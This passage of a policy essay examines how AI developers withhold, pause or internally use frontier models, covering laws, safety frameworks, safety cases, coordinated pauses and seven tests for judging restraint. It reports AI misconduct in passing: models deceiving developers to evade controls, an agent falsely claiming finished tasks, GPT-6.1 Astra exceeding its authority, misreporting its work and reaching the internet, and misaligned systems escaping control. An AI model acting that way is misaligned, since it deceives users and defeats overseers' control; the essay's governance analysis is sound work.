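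SB 53 also applies only to severe harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that falsely tells a user that it has finished a task would usually fall below that threshold.

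In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act. It prohibited deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training and testing. Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The first version might have forced a company to stop using a dangerous model internally, whereas the final law mainly requires the company to describe its safeguards, follow its own framework and report incidents.

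The EU AI Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes a developer's own model used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If an unreleased model writes or runs software that a public chatbot depends on, a regulator could argue that its work is essential to that service, so the exclusion does not apply. A regulator would find it much harder to apply the Act to a model used only for experiments.

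Under the Code of Practice, developers promise to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. This can reveal a danger before release. But a developer that never intends to sell a model in Europe can argue that the commitment does not apply.

Someone who suspects that an internal model is unsafe therefore has little to examine. California's law protects employees with safety responsibilities who report a serious danger. This protection may matter more for internal models than for public ones, because internal models have no customers who might notice a fault.

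### The objection that withholding removes a system from scrutiny

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) made the fullest early case against secret internal use. It argued that the most capable systems will usually be used inside the companies that build them before outsiders know what they can do. If such a system has faulty aims and helps with AI research, it could pass those aims on to later systems or gradually escape its developers' control. Even a system that works as intended could give one company great economic power before the public or the government noticed.

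Secrecy weakens oversight in both situations because it excludes the people most likely to object. Customers cannot report faults in a model they cannot use, outside researchers cannot test it, and legislators do not ask about a capability they have not heard of. That leaves employees of a company that may profit from continuing. Stix and colleagues therefore proposed that developers extend their frontier safety frameworks to internal use, decide which employees and systems may use a model and for what, and share key information with selected outsiders, including governments.

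The report found in April 2025 that rules for internal use were largely absent. SB 53 has since filled part of that gap, because a state office now receives summaries of risks from internal use. The objection still applies to public scrutiny, as GPT-6.1 Astra shows. This does not mean that OpenAI withheld the model to avoid scrutiny. If that had been its aim, it would have had little reason to let its head of safety systems tell reporters about the model's faults. Releasing a faulty agent would also have been a poor way to get it tested, because customers would have borne the harm and outside testers could have examined the model without a public release.

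Developers have security reasons for some secrecy. If a developer announces an unusually capable model, thieves learn which weights are worth stealing, and competitors may hurry. A detailed account of how a company monitors its agents could help an intruder avoid detection, or teach a later model to do the same if the account entered its training data. As with Mythos Preview, details of unpatched software flaws could help attackers. SB 53 allows developers to remove information from public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

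These reasons justify keeping weights, unrepaired flaws and monitoring details private. They are weaker reasons to exclude regulators and independent testers, who can work under confidentiality agreements, although each additional person with access adds some risk of a leak. They hardly explain why the public could not see how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority or misreported its work. OpenAI had published its tests of the same kinds of behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, and a failure rate would not help anyone steal a model or break into a computer.

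## Criteria for telling restraint from avoidance of scrutiny

OpenAI told reporters what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, but not how often the model failed or what result would have been good enough. A company that only wanted to keep an awkward model away from outsiders could have given the same explanation. Researchers, industry groups and developers have proposed criteria for deciding when to hold a system back. Most of these also help outsiders judge such explanations, because they set out what a developer with good reasons should be able to show.

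### Questions to ask before building or releasing

Eric Baumer and Six Silberman, who study how people interact with computers, asked in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011) when designers should decide not to build something. They suggested three questions:

- Could a low-tech or non-technical approach work equally well?
- Would the technology cause more trouble than the situation it is supposed to improve?
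- Does it solve the problem itself, or only a version of the problem that a computer can handle?

The third question fits the researchers who refused to improve pre-trial decision algorithms because they had come to see the system itself as the problem. The questions are less helpful for a general-purpose model, which may suit one problem but not another. They also concern whether to build a system, but a developer deciding about release has already built it.

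The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which companies, universities and civil society groups developed together, recommends that developers set guidelines on when not to release a model. This is a minimum practice even for specialised models with little potential for harm. The guidance also recommends reviewing a model again after a major update. But it leaves the content of the release rule to the developer, so almost any written rule would meet the recommendation. Such a rule is still useful if the company publishes it beforehand, because outsiders can then compare it with what the company does.

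Commey proposes something more specific: a memorandum that records the reasons for each release decision. It would state:

- the period the decision covers
- the groups it affects, such as defenders and different kinds of attacker
- each group's chance of getting the capability if the developer restricts the model, and if it releases it
- the evidence for how much harm or protection each group would produce with it
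- the events that would reopen the decision.

Commey gives four examples of such events: a foreign developer publishes comparable weights, the cost of running models falls sharply, someone removes a model's safeguards, or the developer fails to deliver the protection it promised. Any of these should trigger a review before the next generation of models. If selected defenders get a model early, the developer should also tie the later release to concrete results, such as tested patches and help for organisations that could not install them alone. Commey warns that without such records, nobody can tell whether early access gave defenders a head start or was a privilege that never protected anyone.

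The memorandum would depend on numbers that nobody has measured, and a developer could choose estimates that favour the decision it already wanted. But outsiders can later check a written estimate against events. If a company predicts that attackers will need a year to find a substitute and an equivalent open model appears after four months, outsiders will have reason to trust its next prediction less.

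### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Frontier safety frameworks are supposed to settle some of these decisions in advance. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they set conditions for halting development and deployment if a developer's safeguards are inadequate.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains how such conditions should work. The developer first decides how much risk it will accept, in terms of the probability and severity of harm. It then pairs a threshold for danger with a threshold for protection. For example, a company might decide that once a model can guide a novice through most steps of making a known pathogen, its filters must block 99.9 percent of requests for that help. If the model has that capability and the filters block less than that, the company pauses. A company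 that never says how much risk it accepts still decides this when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders cannot see or question the decision.

Thresholds work as a check on restraint only if they are public and cover the danger in question. OpenAI kept its thresholds for gpt-oss secret. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, but its policy had no threshold for that ability.

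Safety cases put more of the burden of proof on the developer than thresholds do, because the developer must make a positive argument for safety before continuing, rather than continuing until a test reveals danger. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Stelling and colleagues describe three usual lines of argument: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and that safety cases can also inform decisions about internal use.

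On 28 September 2026, the day it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any developer continues reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the initial guidelines, under which developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, track whether models recognise tests, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and run live monitoring that can pause training automatically.

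These guidelines covered only training, so they did not say whether OpenAI's staff could keep using a model that the company had judged unfit for customers. OpenAI filled part of this gap on 18 November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers. It adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, though both groups belong to OpenAI's own organisation.

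It is also unclear whether anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for a very capable model. Long (2026) points out in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and specifying the conditions in which it will operate. An agent that finds a way onto the internet, as OpenAI's did in September, is operating outside the conditions that a safety case would assume.

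This doubt supports caution, but it could also excuse indefinite secrecy, because a company could withhold any model on the grounds that its safety case is incomplete. The company should therefore identify the part of the argument that failed. Outsiders can later check a specific statement, such as "We cannot show that the agent asks permission before using a new password", more easily than a general statement that the safety case is not finished.

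### How firmly developers bind themselves

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, examined what twelve companies had promised. Stelling and colleagues scored each company's framework on 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve promises on each criterion would have scored 51 percent. The difficulty of the subject therefore explains only part of the low scores, because companies had left out promises their competitors had already made.

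The weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues found are directly relevant to pauses. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Some had weakened their promises over time, and without a record of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had revised a promise sensibly or backed away from it.

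The scores measure documents rather than behaviour, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. The scores also date from before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by a company that is not ahead may leave the lead to someone less careful. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when competition is closest, and it depends on Anthropic's own estimate of its lead.

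OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar exception. Since April 2025, it has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause better than a silent change of standard, such as Google's after ChatGPT. Still, Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, they could weaken their standards together.

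The law adds little pressure. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine would cost such a company less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The rule also gives companies a reason to make weaker, vaguer commitments, which are harder to violate.

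Anthropic has shown restraint since it dropped the pledge, but in a way that is hard to check. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and gives Anthropic time to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects.

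Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened, since nobody else saw the original November date and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. The article also includes the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing. A false statement there carries legal risk, which makes the prospectus more credible than an essay, but it doesn't specify what the company has to achieve before January.

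### Agreements to pause together

A developer that fears losing ground has less reason to abandon a pause if its competitors pause too. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and notifies the others, and they pause related work as well. Everyone then studies the danger and resumes only after putting adequate safeguards in place. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise this:

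- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- They agree among themselves to pause.
- They all use one auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- The law requires them to test and pause.

The scheme addresses the unilateralist's curse, because one developer's discovery restrains everyone. But it can also cause the opposite problem, in which one developer's false alarm pauses everyone. If five developers take part and each has an independent 10 percent chance a year of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one unnecessary pause in a year is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. The shared investigation could end a mistaken pause quickly. A developer might also avoid looking hard for dangers, since a failed test would stop its own work first. Alaga and Schuett considered competition law a serious obstacle, because it usually forbids competitors to agree to hold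 back their products.

By September 2026 Sam Altman had raised a similar idea at an OpenAI staff meeting, a voluntary pause alongside rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), who reported this in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that the laboratories might find it hard to agree. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause could have relieved that shortage too, which is another reason to ask for evidence beyond a company's stated motive.

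OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more concrete proposal on 22 November, asking developers to commit to common limits that they would not cross until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He gave a successor to the present method of monitoring a model's written reasoning as an example of the progress required. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that he had written in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

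Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values mean better predictions. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

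The Vanguard USA reports the values that OpenAI published. GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. OpenAI then moved to a model at about 0.76, which began solving open mathematical problems, and the company expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If the values use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the model at 0.76, and would be about 50 percent in the expected range.

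An advantage of the measure is that it changes gradually, so developers could see a limit approaching before a model had the abilities they feared. But Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses:

- Developers use different training data and test texts, so their values are hard to compare.
- A given value does not correspond to particular abilities.
- Letting a model reason in steps makes it more capable without changing its perplexity.
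- Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach.

Step-by-step reasoning is probably the most serious problem, because a company could stay within a limit and still build a much more dangerous system. Pachocki therefore wanted other measurements too. An independent body could make values easier to compare by testing every model on the same secret text. Such a comparison is currently impossible because OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify them.

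The proposal is also incomplete. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed to the proposal. The choice of limit would matter commercially, because a limit just ahead of the leading laboratory would stop that laboratory first and let the others catch up, while a limit it had already passed could preserve its lead.

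Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on the idea on 30 November. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and cited the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's own September pause as a reason for common standards. They did not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Without enforcement, a developer could sign the agreement and then secretly exceed the limit, so common limits need outside inspection at least as much as one company's pause does.

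### Seven tests

The proposals and cases together suggest seven tests. Four take at least their main idea from published proposals. The other three, on outside access, internal use and consistency, go further than their sources by using a developer's conduct as evidence of its motive.

| Test | What the developer should be able to show | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Named harm | A specific harm, with evidence that this system could cause it | Proposed in safety frameworks, safety cases and by Commey |
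| Effect beyond substitutes | The people it worries about cannot easily get an equivalent elsewhere | Proposed by Kapoor and colleagues and by Commey |
| Condition for ending | A date, result or event that would end or reopen the decision | Proposed by Alaga and Schuett and by Commey |
| Useful work | Tests, repairs or safeguards that needed the extra time | Proposed by Commey for defender-first windows; extended here to other delays |
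| Outside access | People it does not control have examined the withheld system | Inferred from GPT-2, LaMDA and AlphaFold 3 |
| Equal internal standards | Its own staff accept no more risk to others than it would allow customers to cause | Inferred from Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, building on Stix and colleagues |
| Consistency when costly | It kept to its standard when doing so lost money or a lead | Inferred from Google's chatbots and Anthropic's military refusal, building on CSET's costly signals |

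The first four tests mostly concern whether a decision is justified. A developer with selfish motives can pass them, and its decision may still be right. The other three are more useful for judging whether the developer is avoiding scrutiny, although outside access also improves the evidence about harm.

Standards for internal and external use are equal if the risk to other people that remains after precautions is similar. The rules can differ, since employees can take precautions that customers cannot. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* falls short of this standard because its risk process covers models the company has deployed externally but only "in some cases" those it uses internally.

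### The tests applied to the cases

In the table below, "partly" means the evidence is incomplete or the developer passed for only some of the period. "Unknown" means the public evidence is missing, and a dash means the test does not apply to the case. The entries use everything public by early December 2026, including facts that came out after the decision.

| Case | Named harm | Beyond substitutes | Condition for ending | Useful work | Outside access | Equal internal standards | Consistent when costly |
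|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meena and LaMDA | Partly | Unknown | No | Partly | No | Unknown | No |
| Police facial recognition | Yes | Partly | Varied | Unknown | Varied | — | Varied |
| First version of Claude | Partly | Unknown | No | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AlphaFold 3 code | No | No | Partly | Unknown | Partly | No | Unknown |
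| gpt-oss, second delay | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's military limits | Partly | Unknown | Partly | — | Partly | — | Yes |
| Mythos Preview | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Unknown |
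| GLM-5.3 | Partly | Unknown | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Partly | Yes | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly |

The entries for GPT-2 and Mythos Preview say "partly" for substitutes because others had comparable systems before the restriction ended. The "no" for the suspension of Fable 5 is based on Anthropic's own tests of other models. GPT-6.1 Astra gets a "yes" because its faults threatened honest customers, who avoided them by staying with GPT-6 Astra.

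Mythos Preview fails the internal standards criterion because Anthropic limited its partners to security work but not its own staff. It is rated "partly" on the cost criterion because the evidence comes from the company. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back. Anthropic also gained publicity and future customers from the restriction, so its net loss is unclear.

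None of the cases is rated "yes" for equal internal standards, and most are rated "unknown". Developers rarely say which employees use an unreleased model, for what, and under which safeguards. In a small recent step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Tech Trenches. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. Outsiders would need records of the model's use to judge whether the exempt research qualifies.

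The answers should not be added up into a score. A decision can fail a test and still be right if waiting does customers little harm, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose restriction had no stated end condition. A decision can also pass most of the tests and be wrong because the model was never dangerous. An "unknown" differs from a "no" because it is evidence of avoidance only when the developer could have disclosed the information safely and refused to. For example, OpenAI could probably have safely disclosed GPT-6.1 Astra's failure rates.

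### Where the tests conflict

Publishing full proof of a danger may spread it, which is why Anthropic withheld the details of the unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview had found. But preventing that spread requires less secrecy than companies sometimes suggest. A developer can publish how often a model succeeded, what kind of harm it might cause and which threshold it crossed, while withholding the prompts, exploits and laboratory instructions.

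The tests of substitutes and consistency can also conflict. Suppose a company withholds a model, a competitor releases an equivalent one, and the company then releases its own. This is a sensible response, because withholding the model no longer protects anyone, but the company has also abandoned restraint just when restraint began to cost it money. Outsiders can tell the two explanations apart if the company said beforehand that it would reconsider after a comparable release, and if it then shows that the competitor's model is comparable. Google did neither when it lowered its launch standard for fairness after ChatGPT. A biased answer from Google's chatbot would also harm the person who received it, even if a competitor's chatbot was biased too.

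A clear condition for ending a delay can encourage a developer to train its model for the test. If OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-6.1 Astra's successor once the model asked permission in 99 of 100 particular situations, OpenAI could train the model on those situations without making it more careful elsewhere. OpenAI could instead publish the standard and have outsiders choose test situations that its researchers had not seen.

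Staff may need to use the withheld model to do useful work during a delay. Researchers must run an agent to study why it exceeds its instructions, and defenders can repair the flaws it finds only if someone lets it search for them. Equal internal standards therefore should not forbid all internal use, but they do require a developer to separate the work that justifies the delay from ordinary product development, and to keep records showing which of the two the model was used for.

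### How confidential outside review could help

A reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can examine dangerous evidence without publishing it. Embedded assessments go beyond reviewing a finished report by letting outsiders study a company's internal systems and practices. According to a summary accompanying GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, this allows deeper and more flexible assessment of risks that depend on those systems. Embedded assessments are particularly suited to checking a company's internal use of a withheld model, since a reviewer could compare the company's rules with its records of who ran the model and why.

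Such a reviewer could publish an answer for each of the seven tests without revealing an exploit or a trade secret. For a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, the reviewer might report that the named fault was real, that it occurred more often than the company's standard allowed, and whether employees had stopped using the model for ordinary work. The reviewer should also list what the company refused to show, so that readers don't mistake a narrow review for a complete one.

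An independent reviewer needs the right to publish its conclusion even if the company dislikes it, and someone other than the company should choose and pay the reviewer. Confidential access alone does not make a review independent. METR saw more of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss than the public did, but OpenAI had to approve METR's account and never showed METR the thresholds. Government review is not automatically better, as the unpublished tests of Fable 5 showed.

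A planned industry body could organise this. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a safety standards organisation by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman has also called for shared norms on evaluating models and on having people attack safety cases to find weak points. A body controlled by the largest developers could make their standards comparable, but it would share its members' interests and might write rules that favour its founders over smaller developers.

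Reviewers also have to look at how people inside a company behave. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports, resigned and argued that new rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. Thezvi quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and adds that people determined to get around a rule will usually manage it. A company could get around these seven tests by inviting a friendly evaluator, setting an easy condition for release and describing ordinary product work as safety research. An embedded reviewer who talks to the staff has a better chance of noticing this than someone who reads only the company's reports.
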